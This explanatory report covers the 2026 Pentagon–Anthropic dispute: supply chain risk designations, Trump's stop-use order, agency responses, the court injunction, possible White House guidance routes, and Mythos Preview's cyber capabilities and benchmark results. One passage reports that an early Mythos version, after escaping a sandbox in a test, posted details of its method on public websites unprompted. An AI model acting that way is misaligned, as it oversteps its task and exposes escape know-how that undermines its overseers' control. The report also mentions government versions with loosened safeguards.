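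There is no sign that anyone issued such an order against Anthropic. The company's April brief warned that the designation "could trigger" one, which implies that it had not yet done so. The brief also says that, as far as Anthropic knew, the government had publicly used the 2018 Act only once before, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. In August the California court reviewed what civilian agencies had done to cut Anthropic off and traced their actions to Trump's stop-use order. A recommendation stays confidential until an official acts on it, so the council could have discussed Anthropic without outsiders knowing. An order would have been much harder to hide, because contractors have to check a federal website for new ones.

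Some of the advice to contractors blurred this distinction. The law firm Mayer Brown called the Section 4713 notice a "FASCSA Order", after the initials of the 2018 Act, and linked it to the standard contract clause for such orders. That clause requires a contractor to look for the banned product in its work, report any it finds within three business days and explain its response within ten. But the Act treats the council's exclusion and removal orders as separate from an agency's own exclusion under Section 4713, so Hegseth's notice probably did not trigger those duties by itself. A&O Shearman, another law firm, also told contractors in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* that some duties under Section 4713 continued after the California court blocked the other designation in March. A cautious company would probably have searched its systems under either reading.

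The designation could still affect a civilian agency indirectly, by making the agency's lawyers nervous or scaring off contractors that also worked for the Pentagon.

### One contractor, three uses of Claude

Suppose a company writes guidance software for a missile under a Pentagon contract. Its engineers use Claude on the missile program, its payroll office uses Claude to check timesheets, and another team uses Claude to build a website for the Department of Agriculture.

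Section 3252 is meant for work like the missile program. The guidance system is part of a weapon, which makes it a national security system, and the Pentagon could order the company to keep Anthropic out of it if the contract has the supply chain risk clause. It is less clear whether the order could cover Claude if the engineers use it only to draft progress reports. The Pentagon's regulation excludes equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", and a general writing tool might qualify for that exclusion.

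Section 4713 makes that question much less important, because it covers ordinary information technology too. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", which would include the progress reports. The company gained little on this program when the California court blocked the Section 3252 designation on March 26, because the Section 4713 designation still applied to the same work.

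The payroll office can keep using Claude under both laws, because payroll is not a national security system and the office is running the company's own business, not performing a Pentagon contract. But if the missile contract requires detailed reports of labor costs and the payroll staff use Claude to prepare them, the Pentagon could reasonably count that as work on its contract. The company would do well to keep payroll separate from contract reporting.

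The Department of Agriculture website is outside both designations because the Pentagon is not the customer. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not barred contractors from using Claude on work for anyone else. Anthropic and the Pentagon largely agreed on this. Amodei had written on March 5 that the designation "plainly applies only to" customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon argued in court that the designation was limited in scope. The Department of Agriculture could still tell the company to stop using Claude, but it would need its own reason or order.

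Hegseth's post of February 27 would have forced the company to give up all three uses or lose its military work. Many businesses took that threat seriously, at least at first. More than a hundred of Anthropic's corporate customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though neither designation required it to. The partner may have been reacting to Trump's order, which did cover the FDA, or it may have decided that Claude was no longer worth the risk.

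## The order to stop using Anthropic across the government

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one of the first agencies to cut off Claude. Less than an hour after Trump's post on February 27, an HHS official told the department's AI leaders that it would disable Claude "in alignment" with the president's directive, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). Hegseth had not yet announced the supply chain risk designation, so HHS cannot have been following it.

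Other civilian agencies also cited the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that his department was acting "At the direction of @POTUS", and an internal State Department message gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes both statements in its August order. None of the civilian agencies' explanations quoted in the order mentions the Pentagon's designation.

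### How the order reached agencies and contractors

To change the technology every agency uses, a president would normally sign an executive order or a memorandum. OMB would then tell agencies in writing what to do and by when. It issued its general instructions on AI, for example, as two numbered memoranda in 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. The General Services Administration (GSA) would update its catalogues and shared platforms, each agency's technology office would change which software its staff could use, and contracting officers would pass the requirement on to contractors.

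Many agencies had only Trump's post to work from. Trump cited no law in it and did not say which agencies, besides the Pentagon, could take six months to comply. NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, while the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) stopped using Claude the same day. One federal technology leader told The Hill that some political appointees seemed to be "proactively ordering staff based on social media". The executive order that Axios reported on March 9 would have formalized the instruction, but Trump had not signed it by the time of the April report.

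GSA acted on February 27 too, and its decision affected every agency because it ran three of the easiest ways to get Claude:

- USAi is a free platform, launched in August 2025, where agencies can test and use models from several companies.
- The Multiple Award Schedule is the government's main catalogue of commercial products at prices GSA has already negotiated. Buyers spent over $52.5 billion through it in the 2025 fiscal year.
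- OneGov is a set of government-wide deals. Under Anthropic's, which GSA announced in August 2025, each agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1.

GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule "in support of" Trump's directive. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's acquisition service, said the same day that the OneGov deal was over. This went further than the directive required, because the OneGov deal also covered Congress and the courts, which a president cannot order to stop using a product, and state and local governments can buy from the schedule.

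An agency that still wanted Claude would have needed its own contract with Anthropic or with a supplier such as Palantir or Amazon. But the agencies' technology offices were blocking accounts and websites.

Contractors were the hardest part, because Claude is often a component of other products. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a cybersecurity tool from a company called Andesite AI that ran on Amazon's cloud and used Claude through it. To comply fully, the VA would have had to check what Amazon supplied to Andesite. Agencies' public lists of their AI uses were little help. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 lists from 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half, but thought this was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using it to write code.

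An adviser at one civilian agency told The Hill that officials also did not know whether the order covered contractors who used Claude, but not directly in their work for the agency. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected the government to bear some of the cost of replacing subcontractors, since the original bids had not included it. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, complained in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* that GSA's removal of Anthropic added to the compliance requirements created by the designation.

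### The OMB directive that Axios mentioned

OMB's step in the usual sequence seems to be missing. In its April 28 story, Axios referred to "the Office of Management and Budget's directive on not using Anthropic in the government", but it did not quote the directive, date it, or say whether OMB had issued it by memorandum, email or phone. No text is public, so that phrase is the only evidence that the directive existed.

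Most of the other evidence suggests OMB issued nothing formal, at least in the first few weeks. On March 2 HHS told its staff that it was "still awaiting more detailed federal guidance", and the next day the VA suspended Claude "until further guidance is received". On March 18, nearly three weeks after Trump's post, The Hill reported that various agencies had received no formal guidance except the post.

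Evidence from the California lawsuit also suggests that OMB didn't order agencies to stop using Anthropic. Anthropic sued the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB, along with 17 agencies. It later conceded that it had no evidence that the Executive Office took part in carrying out the challenged measures. The government's record runs to more than 1,500 pages and includes many internal agency messages, so it would probably contain a written order from OMB if one existed. This isn't conclusive, because the government compiled the record and an instruction by phone would have left little trace.

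It seems likely that Axios was using "directive" loosely, either for Trump's order or for informal advice from OMB about how to follow it. GovExec, in its report on the same draft guidance, mentioned only a phaseout that the White House had ordered. If Axios did mean Trump's order, OMB had no policy of its own to walk back, which would fit its denial to Nextgov/FCW in April. But OMB could have sent a directive between March 18 and March 26, when the court blocked Trump's order, or written only to officials whom The Hill did not reach.

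### What the agencies did

The court's August order gives the fullest account of how agencies responded because it draws on their internal messages. The court also had to decide which agencies had made a final decision to drop Anthropic and which had only taken interim steps. An action was final if it completed the agency's decision-making and had legal consequences, such as ending Anthropic's chance of future business with the agency.

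| Agency | Date in 2026 | What it did | The court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | February 27 | Removed Anthropic from USAi and the schedule, and ended the OneGov deal | Final |
| OPM | February 27 | Blocked access to Claude across the agency | Final |
| State | From February 27 | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, including its work as a subcontractor | Final |
| HHS | February 27 | Disabled Claude, and later called this temporary | Interim |
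| NASA | About February 27 | Ended at least some access | Interim |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | February 28 | Refused a request to use Claude, and later announced a general ban | Final |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | By March 2 | Announced that it was ending all use | Final |
| Treasury | March 2 | Announced that it was ending all use, and had removed the models by the end of the week | Final |
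| Energy | Early March | Its nuclear security arm paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Final |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Early March | Told staff to take Claude off its website | Interim |
| VA | March 3 | Suspended access pending further guidance | Interim |
| Homeland Security | Early March | Ordered firewall blocks for all users | Final |
| Commerce | Early March | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Interim |

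Anthropic had also sued the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts, but conceded that it had no evidence they had done anything.

The government argued the agencies were doing "internal IT housekeeping" and choosing among optional AI models. That might have been believable for one agency, but it is much harder to believe when so many made the same choice within about a week and said the president had told them to.

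The court's categories are a poor guide to how disruptive each cutoff was. In the court's view, HHS took only an interim step. On March 2 it told its divisions to plan for alternatives without "implementing changes now", but it had already switched off Claude for thousands of employees with a few hours' notice, and an HHS leader told The Hill that people had lost their chats and code. The Treasury made a final decision, yet its spokesman told FedScoop that the engineers had moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools. The State Department had built its chatbot, StateChat, to work with more than one company's models, and by March 2 it had switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026).

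The Department of Energy is harder to classify. In early March, its nuclear security arm stopped working with Anthropic on nuclear weapons risks. But on March 17, a department spokesperson told The Hill that the department was still "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department's national laboratories also used Claude, so the nuclear security arm may have acted on its own while the rest of the department waited.

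### The injunction and GSA's reversal

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's order. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the order, enforcing anything they had done in response to it, or keeping in place any guidance that implemented it. She delayed the injunction by seven days. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

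On April 3, GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement and said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to "the status quo in effect prior to February 27, 2026". The only reason it gave was the injunction. Anthropic's models would return to the Multiple Award Schedule, to a tool called GSA Chat and to the services GSA runs for others, which presumably include USAi. GSA did not mention the OneGov deal, so it was unclear whether agencies could get Claude for $1 again.

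In a status report on April 6, the government told the court that other agencies had also withdrawn their guidance against Anthropic and restored access, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now* (2026). The Pentagon had sent its leadership a memorandum about the injunction on April 2, but the government also said the department would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). Lin had expressly allowed this. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully choosing another supplier.

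The injunction also did not name every part of the government. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, lists the 17 agencies the injunction covered. The list omits the Executive Office of the President and seven of the fifteen Cabinet departments, including Agriculture, Justice, Labor and Interior. FedScoop had named Labor and Interior among the departments that might have to remove Anthropic's tools. Lin's order extended to anyone acting "in concert or participation with" the named agencies, but it is debatable whether that included a department following Trump's post on its own. The omissions probably mattered less once GSA had promised to reopen its catalogue, which all the omitted agencies could use.

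The injunction did not name OMB, so if OMB did have a directive, it could arguably have left that directive in place, but the 17 agencies the injunction named could no longer lawfully follow it.

### What was in force on April 28

By the day of the Axios report, the injunction had blocked both Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation for almost four weeks. It was unlikely to lapse soon. A day earlier, the federal appeals court that covers California had agreed to the government's request to put its appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's other case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Section 4713 designation was still in force, but only for the Pentagon's purchases and its contractors' work on them.

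On April 28, neither the Treasury nor HHS was under a binding order to stop using Anthropic. A department not covered by the injunction, such as Labor, could still have read Trump's post as an instruction to stop. For the other civilian agencies, the remaining obstacle was mostly caution.

Officials had reasons to be cautious about buying Claude. Trump had not withdrawn his post, and a successful appeal could have restored his order. Officials might then have had to cancel the contract and explain to the White House why their agency had signed it. Staying with OpenAI or Google avoided that risk, and the injunction did not require anyone to return to Anthropic.

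Axios reported on April 16 that agencies were asking OMB whether they could use Mythos Preview, even though a court had already blocked the order against using Anthropic. Some of this was ordinary caution about a model with unusual hacking abilities, and Anthropic was letting only selected organizations use it anyway. But the questions suggest that agencies also wanted someone at the White House to approve its use first.

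Contractors were in a similar position. An industry source working inside federal agencies told The Hill that most providers were taking a "dual-track approach", waiting for clarity while preparing to replace Claude if they had to. The Hill published this in *White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight* (2026) on May 6, more than a month after the injunction took effect. Contractors had some protection by then, because the government's lawyers had conceded in court in March that the Pentagon would not drop a contractor for using Claude on unrelated work. Kilpatrick thought the lawyers' concessions could help a company if an agency later objected to its use of Claude. But a company with both Pentagon and civilian customers still had to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work, and some may have found it simpler to use one model for everything.

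Anthropic faced one more obstacle, which had little to do with the designation. The Hill reported that GSA had proposed in March to add a term to its schedule contracts that would let agencies use AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The term would bind AI companies as well as the vendors and subcontractors that use their models. If GSA adopted it, Anthropic could return to the catalogue under the injunction and then have to leave again over much the same wording it had refused in February.

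## How White House guidance could let agencies past the designation

The White House never published the draft guidance. The best way to judge what it could have done is to look at what each official who might have signed it had the power to change. "Bypassing" the designation could mean any of these results:

- civilian agencies, such as the Treasury, buy Anthropic's models;
- intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), use them;
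- the Pentagon signs contracts with Anthropic again, and its contractors use Claude on Pentagon work.

The White House could have opened civilian purchases on its own. NSA use and new Pentagon contracts depended on Hegseth or his officials, unless Trump was willing to give them orders.

| Route | Who signs | Civilian agencies buy | Pentagon intelligence agencies use | Pentagon and its contractors contract again |
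|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Yes | Only if it instructs the Pentagon | Only if it instructs the Pentagon |
| OMB memorandum | The OMB director | Yes, if Trump's order is withdrawn or blocked | No | No |
| Exemption from the Pentagon's removal order | The Pentagon's chief information officer | No effect | Yes, for critical missions | Only for a critical mission |
| Withdrawal of both designations | Hegseth | Removes one reason for caution | Yes | Yes, if the two sides agree on terms |
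| Separate version of a model | Anthropic and the customer | Yes, if nothing else stops the agency | Only with an exemption | No |

### An executive order

Trump had issued the stop-use order himself, so he could withdraw it. On April 28 an injunction was already blocking the order for 17 agencies, but an executive order withdrawing it would have covered departments the injunction did not name, such as Labor, and would have stayed in effect even if the government won its appeal. Cautious officials would also have known that the White House would not blame them for buying Claude.

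Trump could have used an executive order to address the designation, since executive orders can bind the Pentagon. But neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 contains a presidential waiver, and both leave the decision to exclude a supplier to the head of the agency. Trump could have told Hegseth to lift the designation and fired him if he refused. It is less clear whether Trump could have lifted it himself, because lawyers have long disagreed about whether a president can make a decision that Congress assigned to a department head. Either way, he would have been publicly overruling the Pentagon. If the aim was to "save face", as a source told Axios, the draft probably left the designation in place.

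An order could also have let agencies work with Anthropic again, but on terms the company would not accept, if Trump had included the contract language on vendors' control that officials were circulating that spring.

### An OMB memorandum

The director of OMB signs its memoranda, and executive agencies are expected to follow them. A new memorandum could have replaced OMB's earlier directive against using Anthropic, if there was one. It could not have revoked Trump's order, because OMB works for the president. The director would have had to get Trump's approval or rely on the injunction.

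The memorandum would mostly have been useful for reassurance and practical advice. OMB could have told agencies that the Pentagon's designation did not bind them and that each agency head could assess and accept the risk of using Claude. It could also have set conditions for Mythos Preview, such as which systems the model could reach and who had to approve its use. According to April press reports later cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, OMB was "setting up protocols" for agencies to begin using Mythos. These protocols seem to be the closest match to the guidance Axios described, judging by the meetings with companies, which were partly about best practices for deploying the model.

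OMB had less influence over the Pentagon. Its two 2025 AI memoranda exclude national security systems, and a new one probably would have too. Even if a new memorandum had covered the Pentagon's ordinary office systems, OMB could not have canceled a determination Hegseth had made under a statute.

### Exceptions to the Pentagon's removal order

Procurement law provides waivers for exclusion and removal orders, which are a different kind of order from Anthropic's designation. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Acquisition Security Council sets the procedures for requesting and approving exceptions to these orders, for example when an agency has found another way to reduce the risk. A standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook, lets a contractor ask for a waiver (*Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders*, 2023). SamSearch's *FAR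 4.2305* summarizes a companion rule that lets an agency seek a waiver for all its work, for particular purchases or for a limited time.

No one appears to have issued such an order against Anthropic, so there was nothing to waive. Some contractors read the rules differently, and TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other technology trade groups joined, treats the standard clause as also covering the Section 4713 designation. Even if the clause does cover it, the White House could not have granted the waiver, because the clause gives that power to the official who issued the order.

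The Pentagon's own removal memorandum contained the exception that mattered. In it, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote that she alone could grant exemptions, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A unit had to show that it needed Claude for a "mission-critical" activity directly supporting national security operations, had no viable alternative, and had a plan to reduce the risks. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that she would grant exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", but that they could last beyond the six-month phase-out. According to TechNet's brief, the memorandum otherwise "prohibits waivers". Since a Pentagon unit had to make the request, a contractor apparently could not apply for itself.

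Davies issued a second memorandum on April 2. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), it was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It also restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 29. The California injunction was just taking effect, so Davies probably dropped the wording most likely to conflict with it while continuing to remove Claude.

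An exemption was the most natural route for the NSA, which belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The Director of National Intelligence probably could not have released the NSA from the designation, because Hegseth had issued it as head of the Pentagon.

The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos Preview, but it is not clear on what authority. It may have had an exemption, been relying on the phase-out period, or been using the model without paying. The California court noted that Anthropic had put substantial resources into securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". Both supply chain laws are about purchases, so a free trial might fall outside the designation, although Davies had ordered Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems regardless of how the department had obtained them.

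Exemptions would have let the White House act without publishing anything. Officials could have asked Davies to approve an NSA team's request, and Hegseth could have kept the designation, since the memorandum already allowed exceptions. But a few approvals for critical missions would not have reopened the Pentagon to Anthropic.

### Withdrawal of the designation

Hegseth could have let the Pentagon buy from Anthropic again by withdrawing both designations. Withdrawing only the one under Section 3252 would have changed little, because the injunction was already blocking it. In September, the government's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

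He could also have narrowed the Section 4713 designation, since the U.S. Code lets an agency head limit an exclusion to particular purchases. Exempting defensive cybersecurity, for example, would have let the NSA and the military's cyber teams buy Mythos Preview while the ban continued elsewhere.

The law gave him two chances to do this without seeming to back down. Because he had used the urgent procedure, he still had to give Anthropic a hearing and then make "any appropriate modifications". That process was probably still open when the April report came out. He also has to review the designation every year, so the first review should be due by March 2027. He can delegate the review to an official one level below the deputy secretary, which seems to include Emil Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic.

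Withdrawing the designation would have helped contractors before it helped Anthropic sell to the Pentagon. Once the department had also rescinded Davies's memorandum and removed the ban from its contracts, an engineer at a missile company could have gone back to using Claude as a tool. But Hegseth's January strategy still required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract to buy AI. To supply Claude to the department, directly or through Palantir, Anthropic would still have needed the agreement it had failed to reach in February.

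### A separate version of the model

Barbaccia's April email raised the possibility of giving agencies "a modified version" of Mythos Preview. This would not have needed a White House signature. Anthropic and an agency, or a supplier such as Amazon, could have agreed on a version of the model and its terms of use, and the agreement would have bound only them.

Anthropic had helped a government agency get past Claude's refusals before. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government until the agency could use the model for its work. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, also has looser controls than the commercial version, whose safeguards can intervene when they detect harmful use. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic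 cannot see the scores.

No one said publicly how Mythos Preview would be modified for civilian agencies. The changes could have addressed worries about hacking, for example by limiting what the model would do or keeping it on an isolated network.

A custom model would not have got around the designation at the Pentagon, because Hegseth had excluded all of Anthropic's products and services. It also would not have answered the Pentagon's stated concern. In the California case, the government's lawyers said they feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". A version that Anthropic had modified for the government would have been an obvious target for that suspicion.

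### Whether guidance could have calmed the dispute

The argument that the guidance could let agencies past the designation depends on Trump and Hegseth having acted separately. Trump could have withdrawn the stop-use order while Hegseth kept the designation, without the Pentagon having to retreat in public. Civilian agencies would have got the models they wanted, Anthropic would have recovered much of its government business, and fewer departments would have had a stake in the dispute.

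But the designation would still have been in force, and the disagreement over contract terms would have remained. Three weeks after the April report, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On that view, settling the dispute over the two existing restrictions would not have been enough, because Anthropic might later have added others.

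In the California case, the judge understood the government's lawyers to have conceded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. If the Pentagon objected because it could not trust the company whatever the contract said, White House guidance on civilian purchases would not resolve that objection.

Guidance might have worsened relations between the White House and the Pentagon. TechNet's brief supporting Anthropic, filed six days before the April report, had already cited the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview as a sign that the security rationale for the designation was a pretext. In August the California court similarly wrote that the government had not explained why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The Pentagon could reply that a model safe enough for the Treasury may still be too risky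 for a war. But formal White House approval would have given Anthropic better evidence than press reports, so the Pentagon had a reason to oppose the guidance.

Friendlier relations with the rest of the administration do not appear to have changed the Pentagon's position over the summer. On September 2 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side". Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and for the defense industry. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House, after friction involving Amodei. Brown's larger role may have helped with Lutnick, but it evidently did not persuade Michael.

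Guidance could therefore have confined the dispute to the Pentagon, which would have helped Anthropic and civilian agencies a good deal, but it probably could not have ended the dispute.

### Contractors with civilian and defense customers

Many contractors could not easily have benefited from guidance for civilian agencies. Suppose a company sells the same scheduling software to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Air Force, and its engineers use Claude to write some of the code. OMB's approval would have resolved the issue for the VA, but the Air Force could still have objected to the software.

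In principle, the company could have kept its work for the two customers separate, because the designation covered only Pentagon work. Orders under the 2018 Act are narrower in this way than Section 889, the ban on Huawei equipment, according to an article in the National Law Review.

Separating the work can be difficult in practice. TechNet's brief says that companies use Claude to write code, test security and find vulnerabilities throughout their products, and that they often cannot tell afterwards which lines Claude helped write and cannot cleanly remove them. The scheduling company could have maintained two versions of its software, one built without Claude, but it would have paid for much of the work twice. TechNet also says that replacing Claude would take some of its members at least six months. TechNet represents an industry that wanted the designation overturned, but its claims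 are plausible for software that many customers share.

The company would also have had to certify its compliance in writing. Davies's March memorandum gave contractors 180 days to do this, though the trade groups said the Pentagon was asking some contractors to start within days or weeks. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, warned that using Claude for proposals or software on Pentagon contracts could lead to inaccurate certifications. It advised companies to check for Claude in products they had bought as well as in their own work. A company that missed one of those uses could have given the Pentagon a false statement, and an OMB memorandum about civilian purchases would have been a poor defense.

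The military's instructions could also be broader than the legal rule. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1. Breaking Defense obtained the memorandum, which set that date to leave time for paperwork before the department's own deadline. A contractor could have argued that its civilian work did not concern the laboratory, but few companies want to dispute that with a customer.

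Contractors were also worried about the wider ban in Hegseth's February post, even though the injunction had blocked it. In late April the trade groups were still asking whether a cloud company that hosts Claude among dozens of other models counted as a military "partner", and whether it could offer Claude to customers with no government connection. Anthropic estimated in the California case that if the courts let all the measures stand, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon.

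The White House could have helped a little by promising in its guidance that civilian agencies would not penalize a company for using Claude. But to reassure the scheduling company, the Pentagon would have had to say in writing that it would accept shared software containing code Claude had helped write.

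## What Mythos can do and why agencies wanted it

When civilian agencies cut off Claude in March, most could switch to another company's chatbot or coding tool. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a month later, was harder to replace.

### Why Anthropic held it back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, although GovExec described Mythos as an example of how companies can build a model specially for cyber operations.

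Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

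An attacker could use the same skills, so Anthropic decided against a general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

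Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to selected organizations for defensive work. The eleven outside launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

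Anthropic monitored partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because defenders sometimes need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic's main safeguard was therefore its choice of partners. This helps explain why a government agency could not simply buy Mythos Preview, even where no order prohibited it.

Anthropic also warned partners about the model's behavior. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic thought the final version behaved much better, but still urged partners not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm. An agency would have been wise to test the model on a copy of a network before using it on the real one.

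### Test results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation of Mythos. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and Anthropic's system card together cover the main tests from April. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's next-best model after Mythos at the time.

| Test | Task | Result for Mythos Preview |
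|---|---|---|
| Cybench, run by Anthropic | 35 puzzles from hacking competitions, with ten tries at each | Solved every puzzle on every try |
| CyberGym, run by Anthropic | 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, to reproduce from a general description, with one try at each | 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox 147, run by Anthropic | 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the browser's code into working exploits, with some of the browser's defenses absent | Reliably exploited four different bugs, where Opus 4.6 managed one and did so unreliably |
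| Expert puzzles, run by AISI | Hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025 | 73% |
| The Last Ones, run by AISI | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours | Finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 |
| Cooling Tower, run by AISI | An attack on a simulated industrial network | Never finished |

AISI's network simulations are the most informative about real attacks, because an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

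The April figures probably understate the capability of the model Glasswing partners had. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a 2026 review by the AI research organization Epoch AI, partners had that version from the start.

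Epoch AI distinguished between finding a vulnerability, or weakness in software, and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use that weakness. Press coverage often treated the two skills as the same. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

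The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million to finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The volunteers who maintain curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers.

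Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview probably helped defenders more with assessing flaws than with finding them. It raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were dangerous, so people spent less time checking its findings.

### What a government defender would gain

Federal networks hold email, personnel records and other data that foreign hackers have pursued for years. An agency with Mythos Preview could look for weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker with a similar model did. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so early access was valuable mostly as a head start.

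Agencies would get some of this benefit without having the model. Microsoft and Cisco, whose products are widely used in government, were already using it on their own code, and once Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the Treasury only has to install the update. The vendors could not check software an agency had written for itself or find mistakes in how it had set up its network. Those mistakes can be serious, and the networks in the outside tests that Anthropic described had weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. But an agency can look for many of these with ordinary tools, and after its tests AISI advised organizations to install updates regularly, control access and keep proper logs.

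The bigger limit was the number of people available to fix flaws. ProPublica described dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May, as the company rushed to repair flaws that Mythos was finding faster than the company was used to. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said advanced AI models had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. Teams usually have most of a year to fix the flaws that a year of testing finds.

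Few agencies have engineers like Microsoft's. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, had lost more than a third of its staff, according to Axios. One person familiar with agencies' views told Washington Technology that access was "not some magical silver bullet", since agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. Several chief information officers had decided by June that they could not wait for access. They were working with industry to learn of new vulnerabilities sooner, install fixes faster and automate more of the work, which would help whether an attacker or a defender found the next flaw first.

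### Demand and doubts inside the government

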